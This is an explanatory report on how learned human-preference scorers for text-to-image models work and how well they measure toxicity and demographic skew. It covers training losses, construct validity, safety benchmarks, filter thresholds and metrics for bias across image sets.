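# Measuring bias and toxicity in text-to-image outputs with learned human-preference scorers

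## What preference scorers are and what their scores mean

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators, including diffusion models, start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image, so one prompt can produce thousands of different pictures. Some will look good, but others will show a hand with six fingers or leave out half of what the user asked for.

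Developers can ask people to compare images from a generator's new and old versions, but this is slow and costs money each time. Older automatic measures are a poor substitute. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tested the most common one, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real photographs. Across nine generator set-ups, its results were nearly the opposite of human judgments, with a correlation of −0.900.

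A preference scorer is a model trained on human comparisons of images. It takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, and a higher number should predict that people will like the image better. The best known are ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), developers use scorers to filter datasets, compare generators, pick the best of several outputs, screen finished images for quality and safety, and tune the generator itself. Scorers used for tuning are called reward models.

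Predicting which images people prefer is different from screening images for safety. In this report, toxicity means content in a single image that a stated policy or group of raters defines as sexual, violent, hateful or shocking. Bias can mean that a generator mostly produces images of one kind of person, or that a scorer gives lower scores to images of some groups. The meaning of a preference score depends on how developers train the scorer, and that meaning determines whether the score provides any information about toxicity or bias.

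### From human choices to a number

To train ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed by real users, and chose them for variety. Each prompt came with four to nine images, which annotators ranked from best to worst. Each ranking was then split into pairs, with at most six pairs from four images and 36 from nine. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues instead built a web application in which a user types a prompt, gets two images, and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again.

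Developers usually build a scorer by taking a backbone, a model that already relates pictures to text, and adjusting its weights. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP, which has one encoder for text and one for images. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two lists, which is large when the picture and text match. ImageReward uses BLIP, which combines image and text features inside the network, and a small added network then produces the score. HPSv3 also adds a small network, but to a larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL.

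What turns the choices into scores is the pairwise loss. Write sA and sB for the scores of two images made for the same prompt. The predicted choice is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sA − sB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

The sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 0.4 above B, the probability that the rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a difference of 0.4, the loss is 0.51 if the rater picked A and 0.91 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model's weights over many thousands of pairs to reduce the average loss.

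Some papers write this loss as a divergence between predicted and actual choices, and others as a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking from paired comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that both reduce to log(1 + e^(score of loser − score of winner)). Its own scorer predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score and averages the sigmoid over the two images' distributions, so its prediction can be less confident when a pair is doubtful. On the paper's own test set, this slightly raised the share of choices predicted correctly, from 76.3% to 76.9%.

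The 60% in the example applies to the scale used in training. HPSv2's training formula divides the CLIP similarity by a learned constant, while its published benchmark multiplies the similarity by a fixed 100, so anyone converting a gap between published scores into a percentage has to check the scale first.

### What the loss leaves open

The formula depends only on the difference sA − sB. Adding 5 to the score of every image made for one prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so every predicted choice and every penalty stays the same. This is also true if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. All of these versions fit the training data equally well.

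A raw preference score has no natural zero. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image generator from 2022, averages about 27 on HPSv2's benchmark and −0.24 on HPSv3's, and neither figure measures whether its images are acceptable. The scorers' training gives no basis for a rule such as "discard everything below 0". A developer can fit a cut-off to images that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, but those labels then determine what the cut-off means.

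Comparisons between prompts have the same weakness. Suppose a picture of a nurse scores 1.2 under its prompt and a picture of a welder scores 0.8 under another. No rater compared the two pictures, and the gap may be only the offset between the two prompts. Ma and colleagues report that the generator Kolors averages 11.79 on prompts about characters and 9.87 on prompts about design. These averages don't show that Kolors is better at characters than at design, because the training loss doesn't fix the offsets between prompts. The offsets come from the backbone's earlier training and from how the network generalises, so they aren't random, but they aren't based on human comparisons either.

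Scores can be compared between images made from the same prompt, because the offset that the prompt adds to each score cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This is why leaderboards can work when they compare generators by their average scores on the same list of prompts. It also allows a comparison between two images that share a prompt and differ only in the perceived race or gender of the person shown.

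A 60% preference for A could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that six raters in ten always choose A and four always choose B. Both cases lead to the same score gap of 0.4, because the loss treats disagreement between people as noise around a single scale. The difference matters a good deal when the four who choose B share a background. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the Pick-a-Pic data to personalise generators, fitting rewards to the choices of 631 individual users on the premise that visual taste varies from person to person.

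### Four scorers compared

The four main scorers share the loss and differ in whose choices went into it.

| Scorer | Source | Human comparisons | Raters | Accuracy on own test set | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | Hired annotators, one per prompt, with checkers | 65.1% | 65.3% (annotator with annotator) |
| PickScore | Kirstain and colleagues | 583,747 training examples | 4,375 users of a web application | 70.5% | 68.0% (outsiders guessing the user's choice) |
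| HPSv2 | Wu and colleagues | 798,090 choices | 57 hired annotators and checkers | 83.3% | 78.1% (one person with another) |
| HPSv3 | Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million pairs | 9 to 19 hired annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 76.9% | 76.5% (average agreement among annotators) |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the higher number to the image that people chose. Percentages in different rows are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets 50% on most of these tests but 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, where ties earn half a point. The human agreement figures are not directly comparable either. Ma and colleagues put agreement in the HPSv2 data at 59.9%, while its developers had reported 78.1%, so the two teams must be counting different things.

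Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore superhuman because it beat human judges, but those judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt. PickScore's lead of 2.5 points also amounts to only about a dozen of the 500 test examples. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, argue more convincingly that a scorer can outdo a single person because it learns from many annotators and so approaches their average taste. Even so, one person scored 85.0% against the averaged ranking, higher than HPSv2.

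Preference datasets differ in the instructions given to annotators. Pick-a-Pic users received none and chose the image they liked. Wu and colleagues asked their annotators to judge "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and told them to choose a clearly better-looking image even when the other matched the prompt more closely. The HPSv3 guideline lists detail, artistry and aesthetics, and includes the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Neither guideline mentions harm. Wu and colleagues also filtered out most prompts likely to produce sexual or otherwise unsafe images, so their annotators saw few such images.

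HPSv3 narrowed the range of opinion further. Candidate annotators had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and for the newly annotated images Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This makes the data cleaner but removes the pairs on which people disagree, which would be the most useful in a study of bias. Of the annotators, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40.

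Unlike annotators for the other scorers, ImageReward's annotators had to consider whether an image was harmless, as well as whether it matched the text and was true to life and free of errors. The written guidance told them to usually rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one, even if the more toxic image matched the text better. There was an exception for images "only slightly lacking" in harmlessness that matched the text much better. Annotators also rated each image from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for sexual content, violence and psychological discomfort.

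Almost none of this detail affects the score. The loss uses only the final ranking, which records that one image came below another but not why. An image may rank last because it is violent, because it is blurred, or because it shows a malformed body, such as a horse with five legs. Annotators found malformed bodies, the most common problem, in 21.14% of images, and accidental repetition of objects, the next most common, in 3.16%. The rankings therefore contain far more information about anatomy than about harm. They contain none about content that defames a protected group. Annotators had a checkbox for such content, but Xu and colleagues report that no image in the set was marked with it.

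Ma and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the model by training the HPSv3 architecture on each of the earlier datasets in turn. It predicted 70.6% of the choices in the Pick-a-Pic test set when trained on Pick-a-Pic, and 64.4% when trained on either ImageReward's or HPSv2's data. The architecture was the same each time, so the six-point difference depended on whose choices the model had learned from. "Human preference" in these papers means the preference of a particular group of people following particular instructions, and it may include their preferences about the people in the pictures.

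### Related scorers

Papers often present preference scorers alongside other automatic scores, and Abdel Magid and colleagues call all of them reward models, but the scores measure different things.

CLIP score is the similarity between a prompt and an image, as computed by the unmodified CLIP model. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, so its score reflects how well text and image match and doesn't directly incorporate raters' preferences. VQAScore also measures this match, but its score is the probability that a question-answering model answers "Yes" when given the image and asked whether it shows what the prompt describes.

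The LAION aesthetic predictor, which builders of large image datasets use as a filter, scores an image without considering the prompt. It is a linear model on top of CLIP, trained on people's ratings of individual images. Because those ratings are absolute, its scale has a fixed reference point that pairwise training doesn't provide, though that reference point is only as good as the raters. The supplement to *HPSv3* reports that the open-source predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, and that the team retrained it before using it to select photographs.

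A vision-language judge is a general model that reads both images and text, and that a user prompts to rate or compare pictures. Prompting lets the user ask about one thing at a time, such as whether an image is violent, but the answers also depend on how the user words the question. HPSv3 contains a vision-language model, but it is a preference scorer because training replaced the model's open-ended answers with one number fitted to human choices.

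Ma and colleagues ran several of these on four test sets. The figures are the percentage of human choices predicted correctly.

| Scorer | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
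| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

The aesthetic predictor matched people's choices 76.8% of the time on the HPSv2 test without reading the prompt. That is better than ImageReward and close to the 78.1% rate at which two people agree. Most of what those annotators rewarded must have been visible in the picture alone, which fits their instructions to put looks first. On the HPSv3 test, CLIP did slightly worse than chance, so on that set a match between text and image is almost no help in predicting which picture people will choose.

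All these percentages come from pairs that share a prompt. They give no evidence that a threshold works, or that scores compare across prompts.

### Construct validity

A scorer that predicts people's choices well can still be unsuitable for measuring something else. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' vocabulary for this problem into computing. A construct is a concept that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. Researchers measure it by choosing things they can observe and assuming some relation between those things and the construct, but that assumption can be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a number measures the concept it is said to measure. For example, COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years,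 which depends on the actions of the police as well as the defendant. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature result directly from mismatches of this kind.

One of their examples shows why more data does not always help. When a person's height is measured many times with a decent ruler, the errors average out. The errors in heights from dating websites do not, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The error is correlated with gender, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. Similarly, if a scorer marked down one group of faces, scoring more images would not remove the error.

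Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to generative AI, treating its evaluation as a social science measurement problem. They separate four levels: the broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the measurements. They think machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. For toxicity, that would mean going from a general sense that some images are toxic straight to a score, without writing down what counts as toxic and for whom. Skipping the definition also makes it harder for the people depicted in the images to object, because they could dispute a written definition much more easily than a network's weights. Using a judge model does not avoid this problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same measurement theory to language models used as judges.

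Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to examine validity. For preference scorers, three plain tests do most of the work.

A score has content validity if it covers the concept it is meant to measure, which a reader can often determine from the annotation guidelines. HPSv2 and HPSv3 lack content validity as measures of toxicity because their annotators had no instruction to consider harm. ImageReward partly covers harm, but its score mixes harm with everything else it covers. No single-image score can measure demographic skew, meaning a departure of the people shown across a set of images from some reference distribution. For example, a thousand pictures of doctors may be skewed even though a single picture of a male doctor is not.

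The next test is convergent validity, or whether the score tracks independent measures of the same concept. HPSv3 does well as a measure of preference. Its ranking of 11 generators correlated at 0.94 with a human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. A test for toxicity would have to compare the scores with labels from people applying a written policy. Agreement between two preference scorers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share training data. For example, HPSv3's training data includes 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward.

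The last question is whether the score stays the same when irrelevant features change. This is close to what Wallach and colleagues call discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not simply reproduce some other concept. A measure of demeaning text, for example, should not just measure negative mood. With images, a researcher can test this directly by changing only the skin colour or apparent gender of the person shown and scoring both versions under the same prompt. Which features are irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to measure. If the raters liked pictures of some people more than others, a scorer that reproduces the difference accurately records their choices but is biased as a measure of image quality.

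## Flagging toxic images

To flag toxic images, a developer has to define what counts as toxic, choose a tool that scores or labels images, set a cut-off using images that people have labelled, and report how often the result is wrong. A preference scorer could serve as the tool, but only if it scores harmful images lower than harmless ones. When researchers tested this on pairs of images, the best-known scorers did worse than guessing.

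### Writing the policy

A usable policy names and defines each kind of content it covers. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from regulations and from the user policies of companies such as Midjourney, Stability AI and Google. Its toxicity categories are sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content.

Ten annotators read these definitions before labelling images. For each image, two of them separately decided whether it was safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, picked a category. When they disagreed, a third person labelled the image and the majority decided. An image with several kinds of harm went into the most prominent category, so a picture that is both violent and sexual counts only once. The majority vote hides disagreement, which matters if people from different groups see harm differently.

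Other datasets define unsafe images differently. SMID contains real photographs rated for moral value. In their tests, Li and colleagues treated SMID images rated below 2.5 as unsafe and those rated above 3.5 as safe, and excluded the rest. A filter can therefore do well in these tests without classifying any borderline images.

A policy about sex and gore also misses harmful images that look ordinary. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers fabricated evidence, simulated interfaces and imitations of authority, and includes harmless images as controls. A fake bank login page can be tidy and attractive, so its appeal would not reveal that it is harmful.

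### Classifiers trained on harm labels

The most direct tool is a classifier trained on people's labels of safe and unsafe images. Q16, one of the older ones, uses CLIP to recognise inappropriate images. NudeNet locates exposed body parts. LlavaGuard and ImageGuard are newer and build on larger models that process both images and text. Their prompts define the policy's categories, and LlavaGuard also outputs a reason for its verdict.

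According to Li and colleagues, HEIM, a broad 2023 benchmark for image generators, measures toxicity with a publicly available CLIP model. It uses prompts from the I2P collection, which tend to produce inappropriate images. I2P's own evaluation uses a version of CLIP with further training, and T2ISafety uses ImageGuard. None of the three measures toxicity with a preference scorer.

The choice of instrument makes a large difference. Li and colleagues had people label images from HunyuanDiT, a generator whose output was not in ImageGuard's training data. They then measured each instrument's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On toxicity, ImageGuard reached 0.656 and CLIP only 0.169. HEIM's set-up may differ from this CLIP baseline, but a toxicity figure based only on CLIP needs to be checked against human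 labels.

Li and colleagues also compared several instruments by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the instrument flags. F1 is high only when both are high.

| Instrument | T2ISafety toxicity | UnsafeDiff | SMID | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | – | 0.358 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
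| Multiheaded classifier | – | 0.942 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.400 | 0.530 | 0.666 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.429 | 0.489 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| ImageGuard | 0.779 | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.683 |

The multiheaded classifier and the UnsafeDiff dataset come from the same team, and the classifier's score falls from 0.942 on UnsafeDiff to 0.175 on SMID. ImageGuard also has an advantage in the first column, because that test required the right category as well as the right verdict, and only ImageGuard had trained on those categories. Its smaller margins on the other three datasets are more informative. It beats everything else in the table on those datasets, except the multiheaded classifier on UnsafeDiff. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' performance.

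An overall F1 can hide weak categories. ImageGuard's F1 is 0.930 on sexual content, 0.737 on violence, 0.619 on hate and 0.469 on humiliation. Its errors affect T2ISafety's measure of toxicity, the safety rate, which is the share of a generator's images that ImageGuard labels safe. Over 1,787 prompts meant to provoke toxic content, the rate was 0.826 for the generator SDXL and 0.363 for Vila-u. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but small differences in humiliation could easily come from ImageGuard's mistakes. The figures for hate need particular care, since the paper gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 a safety rate of 0.543 in one table and 0.969 in another.

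### Preference scorers on safer and less safe images

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested preference scorers alongside vision-language judges. Each safety item is a pair of images, and a scorer or judge gets it right by giving the safer image the higher score. The benchmark's first release, from 2024, lists 574 safety pairs.

Of these, 102 show crime, shocking scenes or disgusting things. The team took harmful prompts from I2P and used GPT-4 Turbo to delete the one or two worst words from each. They then generated one image from the original prompt and one from the cleaned version, with the generator's safety filter disabled.

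The other 472 pairs are about nudity. The team gathered nude pictures, located the exposed areas with NudeNet, and used an editing model to paint clothing over them. A model wrote a caption to serve as each pair's prompt. For 177 pairs, the caption was deliberately evasive and described the nude picture in the language of fine art, to try to make a judge prefer it. People reviewed all the pairs and kept those with a clear reason to call one image safer.

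With ties removed, ImageReward gave the safer image the higher score in 38.7% of pairs, HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) in 41.3%, and PickScore in 42.2%. Guessing would get 50%, and GPT-4o got 100%. Each scorer's figure is based on roughly 260 to 500 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the results below 50%.

The published version (2025) expands the benchmark from four perspectives to six, and Chen and colleagues still conclude that vision-language models judge safety more accurately than the smaller scorers. The set of pairs may also have grown, since *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 672 safety pairs. The percentages here come from the 2024 release.

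### What happens to ties

GPT-4o's 100% covers only about a third of the pairs. On the rest it gave both images the same rating, and when those ties count as errors its accuracy drops to 35.3%. The two figures come from different divisions:

accuracy with ties = correct / all pairs

accuracy without ties = correct / (correct + wrong)

We can calculate how often an instrument was right, wrong or undecided from its accuracy on all pairs and its accuracy on the pairs it decided. ImageReward, for example, was correct on 24.9% of all pairs and 38.7% of the pairs it decided, so it decided about 64% of all pairs (24.9/0.387) and got 39% of all pairs wrong. The table applies this calculation to figures from *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), most of which come from the 2024 release. The 2025 paper introduced LLaVA-Reward,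 which has a separate score for safety.

| Instrument | Accuracy without ties | Safer image higher | Less safe image higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 33.3% | 13% | 25% | 62% |
| ImageReward | 38.7% | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| HPSv2.1 | 41.3% | 19% | 27% | 54% |
| PickScore | 42.2% | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 53.6% | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.9% | 13% | 4% | 83% |
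| GPT-4o | 100% | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| LLaVA-Reward (4.2 billion parameters) | 92.1% | 55% | 5% | 40% |

When ties count as errors, PickScore is more accurate than GPT-4o, at 37.2% versus 35.3%. But PickScore gave the less safe image the higher score on about half of all pairs, which GPT-4o never did. The accuracy figures that count ties as errors are therefore misleading on their own.

A vision-language judge usually gives whole-number ratings, so two images often tie. A preference scorer's output has many decimal places, so exact ties almost never occur, and the tester sets a tie threshold, the smallest difference that counts as a preference. If two images score 0.52 and 0.49, the first wins with a threshold of 0.01, but they tie with a threshold of 0.05.

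Raising the threshold can only lower accuracy with ties, because some correct answers become ties and no wrong answer becomes correct. Accuracy without ties rises if most of the scorer's mistakes involve small score differences and falls if they involve large ones. In the 2024 tests, PickScore separated images by wider margins than HPSv2.1, whose accuracy dropped sharply as the threshold rose.

If a harmful image and its harmless counterpart both score 8 out of 10, no cut-off can separate them, so a filter will either pass the harmful one or block the harmless one. A judge that often gives tied scores may need a finer scale or a more specific question.

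The order of the images can also affect which one a model picks. Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023, picked the safer image in 6.8% of safety pairs when that image came first and in 60.1% when it came second. Running each pair in both orders exposes this error.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses MJ-Bench to check a newer judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. It reports accuracy with ties (the share of all pairs the judge got right), accuracy without ties (the share of its decisions that were right), and the average of the two. The first two are useful, but the average, which would be 67.7% for GPT-4o in 2024, is hard to interpret because it is neither of those shares.

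### Why a scorer can prefer the less safe image

Preference scorers reward images that match their prompt. If the prompt describes something harmful, the harmful image matches it better, and a safer version scores lower because it leaves out what the user requested. MJ-Bench's evasive captions are designed to create this conflict. The CLIP score, which measures only the match between text and image, had the lowest accuracy in the table, at 33.3%. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both build on CLIP.

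The 2024 release also reports results separately for the two groups of pairs. On crime, shock and disgust, ImageReward scored the safer image higher 95.5% of the time, HPSv2.1 87.6% and PickScore 86.5%. On nudity, the figures were 18.2%, 15.1% and 32.2% respectively. These results don't combine exactly to the overall percentages, so the decimals deserve little weight, but the difference between the two groups is still large.

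CLIP was not trained to prefer safe images, yet it shows the same contrast as the scorers, with 94.4% on the first group and 7.9% on the second. This makes it doubtful that the contrast arises because scorers recognise violence but miss nudity. The most likely explanation is that CLIP and the scorers received the cleaned prompt for the first group, so the safer image was also the better match. If so, the high scores on crime and disgust mostly reflect text matching.

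In every nudity pair, the safer image is the one that an editing model altered, and the added clothing can look wrong. Annotators for the main scorers had learned to mark down visual defects, so the scorers may rate the nude image higher partly because it is unedited. Even the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, scored the safer image higher in only 37.5% of the nudity pairs.

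A developer can separate these causes by scoring the same two images twice, once with a prompt that describes the harm and once with a neutral prompt. If the order reverses, the scorer is responding to the text. To test for editing defects, the developer can make a harmless edit to the less safe image, so that both images have been edited by the same process.

ImageReward did worst of the three preference scorers, although it was the only one whose annotators were instructed to consider harm. Its single score mixes harm with other qualities. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) criticizes scalar reward models in general for this, saying they "compress multi-dimensional human preferences into a single implicit score", and proposes a weighted set of written criteria instead.

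### Preference scorers as safety filters

Abdel Magid and colleagues list safety screening among the uses of these scorers, but detailed accounts of a preference scorer used as the safety filter in a real product are hard to find. The best-described case is an experiment in MJ-Bench. It used HPSv2.1 and five vision-language judges to choose safer images, then tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each model's choices. People ranked the six tuned generators for safety. The HPSv2.1 version came last, with an average rank of 2.39, though the version tuned with the open model InternVL did almost as badly, at 2.35. The Gemini Ultra version came first, at 1.64.

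Recent papers on tuning use preference scorers more narrowly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore and a second scorer, trained on about 5 million votes, to measure general visual quality. It uses separate rewards to check whether the image contains what the prompt requires and whether it has unwanted additions. *Read It Back* (2026) introduces a reward based on general vision-language models and recommends combining it with standard safety filters, bias audits and human evaluation.

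### A separate score for safety

LLaVA-Reward handles safety separately from other image qualities. Zhou and colleagues start with one vision-language model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each quality they want to measure. They train the adapters for prompt match and visual defects on ImageReward's human ratings, and the safety adapter on 8,100 images from UnsafeBench, each labeled safe or unsafe.

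The safety adapter also uses a different loss. The model's predicted probability that an image with score s is safe is sigmoid(s), and training penalises it for giving a low probability to the correct label. A score of 0 therefore means a predicted 50% chance that the image is safe, whereas pairwise training gives no such reference point. This prediction still depends on the mix of safe and unsafe images in the training data, so a developer has to check it again on the kind of images the filter will be used on.

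On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, the 4.2-billion-parameter version scored 55.2% with ties and 92.1% without. ImageReward, which supplied the data for the other adapters, scored 24.9% and 38.7%. Part of the improvement comes from a connection that gives the network's final step access to the image's early features. Removing this connection lowered accuracy to 39.7% with ties and 81.1% without. An 8.2-billion-parameter version reached 59.2% and 93.6%.

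Classifiers that label images as safe or unsafe did poorly on the same test. LlavaGuard gave both images the same label in about 94% of pairs, and ImageGuard did so in all of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between the paired images. That can't fully explain the result, because 197 of the pairs contrast obvious nudity with a clothed version, and a working classifier should separate many of those. ImageGuard came much closer to LLaVA-Reward on SMID, where the task is to label single images, with an F1 of 73.4 out of 100 against 75.7. A developer who needs a filter for single images should give more weight to tests like SMID.

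Speed also affects the choice. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for LLaVA-Reward, 0.85 for ImageGuard and 4.30 for LlavaGuard, which spends much of that time writing its explanation. LlavaGuard would take nearly 12 hours to process 10,000 images one at a time.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) tunes an image generator without training a safety scorer. CLIP represents each image as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the method treats safety as a direction in that space. Tuning rewards the generator for moving its images in that direction. This removes the need to collect labels, but it also means that no annotator has defined what the direction represents. CLIP agreed poorly with people in Li and colleagues' test, so the results need checking with a measure other than CLIP.

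### Setting the threshold and counting the errors

Whichever instrument is used, the developer should choose the cut-off using labelled images similar to those the filter will process. The developer scores these images, tries different cut-offs, and picks one with an acceptable balance between missed toxic images and false alarms. The developer then measures the error rates to report on a second labelled set that wasn't used to choose the cut-off. Measuring them on the first set would understate the filter's errors, because the cut-off was chosen to suit those images.

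The balance also depends on how common toxic images are. Suppose a filter catches 90% of toxic images and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A service runs it on 10,000 images, of which 1% are toxic.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The filter rarely flags a harmless image, but there are 99 harmless images for every toxic one. Treating the share of flagged images as the toxicity rate would also give 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

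Now suppose half of the 10,000 images are toxic. The same filter correctly flags 4,500 images and wrongly flags 250, so about 95% of its flags are right. Its F1 is 0.92, compared with 0.26 when 1% of the images are toxic. T2ISafety's toxicity prompts produce a mix closer to the half-toxic case: ImageGuard labelled 17% to 64% of the images unsafe, depending on the generator. A precision or F1 figure from such a benchmark can't be carried over to ordinary use, where toxic images may be much rarer.

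In the 1% case, a developer gains far more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few toxic images. Catching all 100 would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%, though 10 toxic images would still get through.

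## Measuring stereotypes and demographic skew across a set of images

A toxicity filter can classify a single image, but demographic skew exists only across a set, and averaging preference scores over the set doesn't reveal it. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every well-made picture of a doctor. A set of 100 pictures of male doctors then averages 0.9, and so does a set with 50 men and 50 women. If the two averages did differ, the cause could be that the scorer gives one gender lower scores.

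To measure skew, a researcher writes prompts that don't specify gender or race, generates many images from each prompt, and labels the people in them. The researcher then chooses a reference distribution and calculates how far the labels depart from it. The researcher's choices at each step can change the measured skew.

### Prompts and sample size

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) used four plain prompts: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Two commercial generators each produced 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200.

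Many audits use prompts that name an occupation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. For each version and occupation, it used five prompt wordings and generated 20 images per wording, for a total of 100. If the true share of men is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 images, 10 with 100, and 5 with 400.

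Gupta and Brown measured how much the share of men varied between the five wordings. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they concluded that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points for an occupation that is 80% male, so noise may account for much of this apparent sensitivity.

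Prompts that specify a person's demographics can't be used to measure skew, because the user has already decided who appears. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) audits 27 generators using 51,300 images. For 30,240 of those images, the prompt specified the person's sex and their ethnicity or nationality. The rest came from prompts that left out at least one of these terms, so they can be used to measure whom the generator depicts by default. The prompts also asked for a person facing the camera with their full face visible, which makes labelling easier but largely removes posture from the study.

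### From labels to a number

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, defined three measures for generated videos that work equally well for still images. The first is a gender score:

gender score = (men − women) / (men + women)

With 80 men and 20 women, the score is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The score ranges from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and is 0 when there are equal numbers of each.

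For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues use seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They compare each group's share of the images with an equal share, which is one seventh:

deviation = group's share − 1/7

The third measure, Simpson's diversity index, is the probability that two randomly chosen images show people from different groups:

diversity = 1 − (sum of the squared shares)

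Suppose 70 of 100 images show White people and each of the other six groups appears in 5. The deviation for White people is 0.70 − 0.143 = 0.557, and for each other group it is −0.093. The diversity index is 1 − (0.49 + 6 × 0.0025) = 0.495, compared with a maximum of 0.857 for seven equal groups. The index would be the same if 70 images showed Black people and 5 showed White people, because it measures how concentrated the images are regardless of which group dominates.

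Comparing generators requires a fixed reference share. With seven groups, an equal share is one seventh, so the lowest possible deviation is −0.143, for a group that never appears. But Cai and colleagues report values as low as −0.248. Their figures fit a reference based on an equal share among only the groups that appeared in each generator's videos, which would be one fifth for VideoCrafter-2 and one quarter for T2V-Turbo-V1.

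Cai and colleagues describe the drop in White deviation from 0.691 for VideoCrafter-2 to 0.638 for T2V-Turbo-V1 as a reduction in White dominance. But if the reference shares were one fifth and one quarter respectively, the White share was about 89% for both, and the deviation fell because Black people disappeared from T2V-Turbo-V1's videos, which left four groups instead of five.

Pooling prompts can also hide skew. A hundred images of male engineers and a hundred of female nurses give a combined gender score of 0, although each occupation is completely skewed. Researchers should calculate a score for each prompt and average the absolute values.

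### Choosing a reference distribution

Equal shares are the simplest reference and need no outside data. Cai and colleagues call this a diagnostic benchmark and do not claim that the real world looks this way. Comparing images with the actual workforce instead shows whether a generator exaggerates existing differences, but a generator that perfectly reproduced an unequal workforce would then count as unbiased.

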